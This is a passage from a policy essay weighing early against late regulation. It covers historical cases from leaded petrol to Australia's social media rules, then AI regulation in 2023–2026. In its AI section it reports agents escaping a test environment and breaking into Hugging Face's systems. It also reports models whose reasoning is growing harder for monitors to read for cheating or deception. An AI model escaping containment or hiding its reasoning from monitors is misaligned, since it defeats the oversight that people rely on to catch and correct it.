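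The longer a harm takes to appear, the more it may cost to reverse the decision that caused it. Suppose removing the hospital system would cost 4 today and 3 more with each year that hospitals rely on it. Removal would still be fairly cheap, at 7, if the harm appeared after one year, but it would cost 19 if the harm took five years to appear. In that case, letting hospitals adopt the system and watching for problems would no longer be the cautious choice it first appeared to be.

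These measurements are imperfect because companies can exaggerate the cost of a rule, and nobody can calculate what share of flaws tests find until the remaining flaws come to light. But a government can start collecting them before it decides whether to limit a technology. For example, it can require companies to report when they discovered each serious flaw, and ask hospitals to estimate the cost of removing a system before they sign a contract for it. Neither step commits anyone to a ban, and both would help the government judge whether waiting is too risky.

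## Historical cases of early and late regulation

Economic models treat the cost of reversing a decision as known, but historians can study what reversal actually involved. Leaded petrol is the usual example of regulating too late, and Britain's Red Flag Acts of regulating too early. Both cases are more complicated than the versions people tell in debates about AI.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, chemists at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the badly timed burning of fuel that can damage an engine. In 1922, before the product went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who managed the research, replied that GM had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", according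 to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and workers who made the additive soon began to hallucinate and die. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counts 11 deaths, while Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. At a federal conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. This was the power problem, which Collingridge described 55 years later. But in 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat, and from 1930 to 1976 about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

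Officials in 1926 had plenty of warnings but lacked measurements of what small daily doses of lead do to people, and hardly anyone independent was collecting them. The government's Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust fumes on animals, but GM paid for the work. The company that made the additive could edit drafts and had the bureau write "ethyl" instead of "lead" in internal letters. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, was among the critics who pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and free of lead dust. For several decades afterwards, industry and the researchers it sponsored were the main source of information. The long wait had little option value because it produced so little independent evidence.

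The industry also had alternatives. Needleman and Gee say that alcohol worked equally well and that experts considered it cleaner. Lead was cheaper, at a penny per gallon treated, and Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year. By 1925 he was telling chemists that no other material would do. Alcohol never received comparable investment, so nobody can be sure how well it would have worked nationally.

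Leaded petrol lost its protection in the 1970s, when American carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but are ruined by lead. GM, which had sold its share of the lead additive business in 1962, no longer earned money from lead and now needed petrol without it. Leaded petrol had almost disappeared from American filling stations by 1986. Type Investigations (2000) reports that the average level of lead in Americans' blood has since fallen by more than 75%. It also cites a 1985 government estimate that up to 5,000 Americans a year had been dying of lead-related heart disease.

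Elsewhere the correction took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, including every country in Africa. UNEP and its partners published a study to rebut the belief that unleaded petrol damages engines, helped refineries convert, and urged governments to import fuel if local refineries refused. All of sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006, so little had kept leaded petrol in use there except habit, old standards and a few refineries. The remaining countries took 15 more years. Innospec, the last company making the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter.

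UNEP cites an estimate that bans on leaded petrol save 1.2 million lives and $2.4 trillion a year. The dollar figure is rough at best because it includes the cost of crimes that childhood lead exposure may cause, and researchers disagree about how strong that link is. The fall in blood lead levels is much firmer evidence that late regulation worked. But the bans came too late for people who had grown up breathing the fumes, and lead remains in the soil.

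Lead paint allows a closer comparison of early and late rules because countries regulated the same substance at different times. Several European countries and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, while the United States allowed it on indoor surfaces until 1971. American authorities are still paying to make old houses safe and arguing in court over who should bear the cost. The countries that acted early did so mostly to protect painters, but their rules also protected children, without regulators needing to know what low doses of lead do to a child's brain.

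### Industrial chemicals and asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control over industrial chemicals. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but they could go on selling about 62,000 existing ones. To restrict any of these, the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome remedy. It usually needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to test it. In 2005 Congress's auditors reported that the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted five.

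The standard was hard to meet even for asbestos, whose dust British factory inspectors had reported as harmful in 1898. The EPA spent ten years preparing its case and in 1989 banned most products containing asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that the EPA had not shown why milder rules would fail, and that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost at least $200 million to save about seven lives.

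The court had a reasonable point about those products. But the EPA did not try again with a narrower ban, and for the next 25 years it hardly used its power over existing chemicals. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still being imported. The obstacle was mainly legal, since companies had found substitutes for most uses. Exempting old products had given them better legal protection than new ones, including some that might have been safer.

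American consumption of asbestos fell by more than 90% between 1973 and the court's decision, and lawsuits were a large part of the reason. This gives some support to the case for ex post remedies. However, asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, and by the time victims sued, the damage exceeded what some manufacturers could pay. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts to victims has paid most of them only a small fraction of what their claims were worth.

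### Late rules that worked

Midgley later invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production in rich countries, with minor exceptions, by 1996.

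Several things made such a fast correction possible. Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments did not have to monitor millions of polluters. Scientists could measure the chemicals and the ozone directly. Substitutes let people keep their refrigerators, although those substitutes existed partly because of regulation. DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it when a treaty looked likely. A government that had waited for good substitutes before regulating might have waited much longer.

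Governments signed the Montreal Protocol decades after CFCs came into use, but before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They started with a partial cut and tightened it as the evidence improved. The delay still had lasting effects, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only in about 2066. Some of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

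The success of American car safety regulation is harder to measure. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when road accidents were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Ralph Nader had accused manufacturers of neglecting safety a year earlier in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Federal standards soon required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Deaths per 100 million miles traveled fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014, an average decline of a little over 3% a year.

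But the rate had fallen about as fast between 1921 and 1966, without federal standards. Better roads, hospitals and driving habits must also account for some of the later fall. However, the rate had been rising in the five years before the Act, so the earlier improvement may have been ending. The federal safety agency has compared crashes in cars with and without particular features, and estimates that safety technology saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers adopted some of that technology voluntarily, and many drivers didn't wear seat belts until states began to require it in the 1980s.

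The Act was fairly easy to carry out because it applied to new cars from a few manufacturers, and drivers could keep driving their old cars until they replaced them.

### The Red Flag Acts

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American free-market think tank AEI, gives one version of a popular story about early regulation. It says that an 1865 law required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-powered vehicle, so cars could go no faster than a pedestrian until Parliament repealed the law in 1896. Bronwyn Howell's warning draws on the same story: pedestrians learned to watch the man with the flag instead of the car.

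In 1836, one operator's steam carriage carried nearly 3,000 passengers around London in about a month, according to Agnew, a historian of road steam. Parliament passed its first general law on such engines in 1861. Nicholson (1982) explains in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* that the law initially helped them by giving them legal recognition and the same tolls as horse-drawn traffic, and that their numbers grew faster.

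But the 1861 law also let people who disliked the engines apply for a daytime ban on local roads. Where a ban was in force, a farmer could not legally drive a steam plough along the road between fields until evening. Lobbying against the bans led to the 1865 Act, which required a person to walk 60 yards ahead with a flag and cut the speed limit to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns. The flag warned people riding or driving horses, because engines frightened the animals and could make them bolt. AEI's objection that an engine is less likely than a horse to escape its driver's control does not address this danger.

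Parliament's *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* dropped the red flag requirement but still required an attendant to walk at least 20 yards ahead and help with any horses. *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, says the first car did not reach Britain until 1888, yet it repeats the story that the flag held cars back. Montgomery's *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths* notes that the annual London to Brighton run celebrates the 1896 law that removed the attendant, though people still think it celebrates the end of the flag.

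Early motorists faced real restrictions even without the flag. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold's imported Benz go by at about 8 miles per hour and chased it. Arnold had nobody walking in front of the car, and he paid more than £4 in fines and costs, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag*. Autocar estimates that Britain had perhaps six cars and no car manufacturer in 1895, which put it about a decade behind France and Germany.

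Historians disagree about how much of that gap the law caused. Some think it stifled the industry, while others put more weight on cheap coal, Britain's success with steam and an engineering tradition that valued craftsmanship over mass production. AEI also repeats Howell's point about unprepared pedestrians, but it gives no figures for how many were hurt.

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted most vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions. The speed limit rose to 14 miles per hour and then, in 1903, to 20, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. The mistake of applying the old restrictions to cars lasted at most eight years after the first car arrived, and few people had any reason to defend it.

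Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines weighing several tons, and they later applied to much lighter cars. AEI is right that legislators often regulate a new technology as if it were an old one, and the Acts are a good example. They are weaker evidence about regulating too early, because the rules that hampered motorists were already old when the first car arrived.

### Embryo research after Warnock

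Britain had more success with embryo research. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended that a statutory authority license clinics and laboratories, and that researchers keep no embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both recommendations in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

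Many members of Parliament wanted to ban embryo research, and a bill to do so won a large majority in an early vote in 1985 but ran out of time. That year, doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body, partly to show that they could follow limits while Parliament decided. Parliament did not pass the Act until 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth but before the research had grown into an industry with much to lose.

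Parliament has since allowed new kinds of research and treatment, including, in 2015, a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. It has kept the 14-day limit, which barely affected research at first because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days, and the limit began to prevent experiments that scientists could otherwise do.

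In the United States, by contrast, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and American researchers fell behind those abroad, according to Chesterman. Private clinics and laboratories faced few national rules, so the American system was stricter than Britain's for researchers who needed public money and looser for almost everyone else. Under Britain's licences, researchers knew what they could do and had a stable basis for doing it.

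Warnock's committee had an easier task than AI regulators do. The debate was mostly about the moral status of an embryo, so the committee did not have to predict how the technology would affect millions of users. Its 14-day limit on embryo research was also easy to apply. No one has found such a clear limit for AI models. The nearest equivalent, a limit on computing power, is a much rougher guide to what a model can do.

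### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 helped shape the commercial internet. Under it, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling by a New York court, which had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. That ruling made it safer for a company to moderate nothing. Section 230 removed that incentive and also protected companies that took down material in good faith.

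The courts soon made the protection very broad. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The posts listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and he received constant abuse and threats. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue America Online for being slow to remove the posts, even though he had told the company about them. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, but for most other claims, the ruling meant that victims could pursue only the person who wrote the post, if they could identify that person.

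The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, said that the private sector should lead and that, where government had to act, it should provide a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". This came close to laissez-faire, but on privacy the administration warned that it would reconsider its preference for self-regulation if industry failed to protect people.

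In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined commercial websites and found that only about a fifth met all of its basic privacy standards. It voted narrowly to ask Congress for a privacy law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The evidence came after three years, when the industry was still small by later standards, but a promise to reconsider achieved little because nothing obliged anyone to act on the findings.

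Supporters credit the light rules with the internet's growth. Online purchases rose from less than 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024, and American companies came to dominate the internet in most of the world. Section 230 probably mattered a great deal to sites that publish users' reviews, videos or conversations, because no company could check every post in advance. It mattered much less to a shop selling its own books. The growth of online shopping is therefore poor evidence for protecting social media from liability, although people often treat the two as a single success.

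International comparisons do not settle the question either. In 2000 the European Union gave websites weaker protection, requiring them to remove illegal material once they knew about it, and it produced few companies as large as the American ones. But European companies also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. China developed enormous platforms under strict censorship, but it also kept many American competitors out. Section 230 may have helped American platforms grow, but no one can say how much smaller they would have been if courts had required them to act on complaints like Zeran's.

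Later attempts to narrow the protection have had little success. In 2018 Congress removed it for some claims about sex trafficking and created a criminal offence, which federal prosecutors used only once in the first three years. Lawsuits have lately had more effect. Social media companies have settled cases in the United States for billions of dollars without admitting wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*.

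After two decades of use, it is still unclear how much social media harms children. CBS News cites a warning from the US Surgeon General that more than three hours a day can double the risk of problems such as anxiety and depression. That figure comes from a correlation, which may partly reflect unhappy teenagers spending more time online. Widespread adoption has made one of the most useful comparisons harder, because researchers can no longer easily find otherwise similar teenagers who have never used social media.

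### Australia's under-16 account restrictions

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. Within days the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Ten Months Logged Out*, an article in the church magazine *Insights*. But one child can have several accounts and can open another.

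The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) and Insights report its first results:

| | At the start | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
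| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

News reports gave quite different impressions of these results. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes a fall of around 20% in account holders, because 10.3 points is about a fifth of 52.4. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) leads with the second row and adds that the reductions were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular. The law covers only accounts, so a child who watches videos without one does not break it. The first row is therefore the better measure of compliance, while the second is a better indication of whether children's lives have changed.

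A smaller study in the British Medical Journal is less encouraging. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29% used someone else's.

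Daily use in the study was stable among children aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among older teenagers, whom the law does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the law may have had a small effect. But the groups were small, and the researchers found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect.

The results of both studies reflect weak enforcement as much as the idea behind the law. Among children who still had an account, roughly one in two reported that no age check had taken place, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. Most of the checks reported to the Newcastle researchers involved a photo or just asked users their age. The regulator is investigating five platforms. The government announced in June 2026 that it would double the maximum fine, and Parliament passed tougher enforcement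 powers in September.

The researchers Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd argue that stricter checks would make more people hand over identity documents and could push children towards sites with less moderation. In Australia, a teenager has also given evidence for a High Court challenge that claims the restrictions violate the right to political communication.

Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to the national law, wanted to reach children before they had formed the habit, and never expected the law to stop every child. Most children who had accounts before it took effect either kept them or opened new ones, as entrenchment would predict. If Malinauskas is right, the effect should appear among children who were eight or nine in 2025, but three months of data are not enough to show whether it does.

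Australia's lower house has passed a bill that would require platforms to keep under-16s away from features such as endless scrolling, recommendation algorithms and like counts, according to 정's South Korean television report *SNS 가입만 막으면 끝*. Such a rule would regulate the product itself, as car safety standards did. But a platform that wanted to keep these features for adults would still have to find out which users are under 16.

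Social media resembles CFCs in that a few companies control most of the market, but it lacks the other two features that made CFCs easier to regulate. A teenager who leaves a platform loses touch with friends who stay, whereas a new refrigerator works just as well if the neighbours keep their old one. And no instrument measures the harm from social media, so the regulator relies mostly on what children and parents report.

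### Comparing the cases

| Case | First warnings | Main rules | What made change hard | Time to correct | Cost of delay or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US phase-out from the 1970s | Profits, refineries, control of research | 99 years worldwide | Deaths, lost intelligence, polluted soil |
| Asbestos in the US | 1898 | 1989 ban, mostly overturned in 1991 | Legal protection for existing products | More than a century | Widespread disease, unpaid victims |
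| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 treaty | Use in refrigeration, aerosols and foam | 22 years in rich countries | Ozone loss until about 2066 |
| US car safety | Early 1900s | 1966 Act | Old cars, dependence on driving | Decades, as drivers replaced cars | About 50,000 deaths a year by 1966 |
| Red Flag Acts | 1820s | 1861 to 1878 | Rules written for heavy engines | Eight years after the first car | A late start for British carmakers, in part |
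| Embryo research in the UK | Before 1978 | 1990 Act | Moral disagreement | Amended without repeal | Experiments beyond 14 days |
| Children's social media in Australia | 2010s | 2025 account restrictions | Habits, friends, weak age checks | Unfinished | Disputed |

Early warnings did not always lead to early action. The governments that eventually succeeded usually had a replacement product available, only a few companies to supervise, or a measurement that was hard to dispute. Two of the worst delays happened when the companies selling a product also controlled the research on it, or when the law made regulators prove too much before they could act.

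Nobody can work out from this table how often early regulation succeeds, because people remember these cases for going dramatically wrong or unexpectedly right. If the 1920s bans on leaded petrol had spread across the United States and lasted, few people would have heard of the fuel, and it would not appear in anyone's list of early successes. Historians also have little reason to write about the thousands of products that caused no serious harm without special rules.

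The harm a rule prevents is also invisible unless others go without the rule, and most early rules have no such comparison. One exception is thalidomide, a sedative that the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve in the early 1960s until its maker supplied better safety data. Her caution would have looked like needless delay if the drug had not caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had approved it.

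Software also differs from lead and CFCs in ways that affect when to regulate it. Hosted software is much easier to correct than polluted soil. But a chemical's properties do not change, so a study begun in 1960 could still guide a rule in 1980. An AI model may be out of use before researchers finish studying its effects, and they would then have to show that their findings apply to its successor.

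## Whether AI has become harder to regulate since 2023

If a technology becomes harder to control as people adopt it, AI should have become noticeably harder to regulate between 2023 and the end of 2026. The United States is the better test because Congress passed no general AI law in those years. The European Union adopted one in 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Neither case isolates the effect of delay, because the same years brought far more capable models, a series of security incidents and two elections that changed who controls Washington. Each of these could have made regulation easier or harder regardless of when governments acted.

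### Open weights and hidden reasoning

The delay argument, in its technical sense, implies that AI systems become harder to alter or withdraw as copies spread. This has not happened to models that run on a company's own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide within about a day of a government order, as fast as any company could have done it in 2023.

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, have become a bigger problem for regulators. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that three years of American chip controls failed to hold Chinese developers back, and that open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are now "at or near the frontier" at a fraction of the cost. This slightly overstates how close they are. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its leading open-weight model on an index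 run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The best closed model scored 58.

Even so, a lag of a few months gives governments a deadline. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, and a closed model learns to break into hospital networks in April. Hospitals then have until about October to repair their systems, because after that anyone can download a model with the same ability. Each open-weight release also adds to the copies that nobody can recall. In 2023 an American rule could have reached Meta, which published the leading open-weight models at the time. An American rule made now would have much less effect on the Chinese companies that have since taken the lead.

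Models may also be getting harder to inspect. The most advanced ones write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable, so an inspector with the same access would learn less. AP describes a similar trend across the industry, where systems are doing more work on their own and it is becoming harder to see how they reach their decisions. This difficulty comes from how companies build and train models, and a law written in 2023 could hardly have addressed it directly, since models that reason at length before answering first went on sale in late 2024.

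Another technical problem is that some dangers arise before a company releases anything, as the incidents of 2026 showed. In July, autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down.

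But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Legislators were quick enough in this case, but the Act as drafted might not have applied to the breach.

### Dependence and investment

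The economic version of the argument predicts that AI becomes more expensive to change as companies build it into their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

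Investment has grown faster than adoption. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this money goes into data centres that companies cannot easily sell for another purpose. A rule that left a tenth of a year's investment idle would waste about $41 billion at the 2025 level and more than $72 billion at the 2026 level.

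This matters more for some rules than for others. A duty to test models would strand almost none of the investment, because a data centre can run a well-tested model as easily as a badly tested one. A cap on the computing power companies may use for training could strand a great deal. Delay has therefore raised the cost of strict limits much more than the cost of testing or reporting rules.

Shareholders have more to lose as well. Infobae puts the market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, at $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and close to $6 trillion in October 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the company lost about $1 trillion in value within days when its chief executive resigned over a scandal in November. AP notes that President Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market. A government that fears a fall in share prices now has more reason to hesitate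 over a rule than it did in 2023.

Dependence on AI is harder to measure and probably shallower than the investment suggests. McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%, so many firms could perhaps stop using it without losing much. About four in five American firms had not adopted it. But some of the new contracts involve systems that are hard to replace. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) appears beside an announcement that DXC, a large technology services company, will integrate Anthropic's Claude model into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Handling a fault in a model may soon require changes to airlines' own software, whereas in 2023 a regulator could have told people to use another chatbot.

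### Lobbying and elections

The argument also predicts that AI companies will use their growing wealth to resist regulation. They do spend more on lobbying. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reported that OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023. OpenAI spent about ten times as much in the first nine months of 2026.

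These sums are still modest for the technology industry. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together declared $5.79 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2026, a record for each company, but Meta alone spent $5.1 million in one quarter of 2023. (A watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, put the three companies' total at $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to their accounting methods.) The number of organisations that lobby on AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2024 but barely changed the following year.

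Lobbying figures also do not show what the lobbying achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's filing does not even show whether it supports or opposes each part of a bill. The history of one executive order is better evidence of influence. In June 2026 the White House asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing for 30 days before release. The period in the draft was reportedly 90 days until the industry lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

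AI companies and investors spent far more on the November elections, but they funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political funding network whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's super PAC. Stigler's theory, which predicts that an industry will pay to influence its regulation, does not predict that one of the industry's leading companies will pay for more regulation, though a company may also hope to shape the rules it asks for.

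Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. It helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. But that victory mobilised its opponents, and after OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

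Public opinion moved against the industry while the money poured in. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in the NBC exit poll two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in the House of Representatives. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several other Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires.

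The companies themselves made it harder to argue that any restraint would be ruinous. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and paused again in September after further incidents. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Several chief executives then said that governments should help to supervise development. After these pauses, a company can hardly object that stopping is impossible, though it can still object that it knows better than an agency when to stop.

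None of this guarantees a law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats are also divided. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. NDTV Profit observes that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. Opponents had the same advantage in 2023, so it explains why Congress is slow but doesn't show that delay has made it slower.

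### American law since the SB 1047 veto

In its legal form, the argument about delay predicts that years without regulation will lead to legal protection for the industry. The American industry has sought such protection, mostly through federal preemption of state laws, and has largely failed.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 delayed AI regulation in California but did not prevent it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The veto still left California with weaker rules, because SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. New York passed a law similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois will soon require independent audits, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report.

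In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then tried to discourage those laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

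Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was one of the earliest broad AI laws in the country. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had decided the dispute, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The order of events does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but it is consistent with the view that a threat of litigation can weaken a law before a judge rules on it. The replacement also supports the claim that early rules are easier to undo than technology, though supporters of early rules will not welcome this example.

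The administration has been less hostile to regulation in its legislative proposals than in its lawsuits. AP reports that the administration called for protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity prices and respecting intellectual property in the framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could build on these points, though he doubted that the result would satisfy their voters. In September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

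Congress's main attempt at a statute shows how slowly it works and how the dispute over state laws has shifted. The draft Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development, ran to 269 pages. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go to as many as eight House committees. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, in what Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process".

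The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this bar with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. The outline also leaves open who would decide whether a state law is stricter. That could matter a great deal when laws differ in kind, for example if a state required fewer audits than the federal government but much faster incident reports.

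Andy Jung of TechFreedom warned in May that preemption would get harder the longer Congress waited, and so far he has been right. The proposed override shrank from a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze, then to three subjects and finally to a floor, while more states passed laws that they wanted to defend. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast. The elections probably explain some of the last step, because Trahan published her outline two weeks after her party won the House, but the earlier steps came before the elections. This is some of the clearest evidence that delay makes a policy harder to adopt, although this policy would reduce regulation.

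### The European Union's postponed duties

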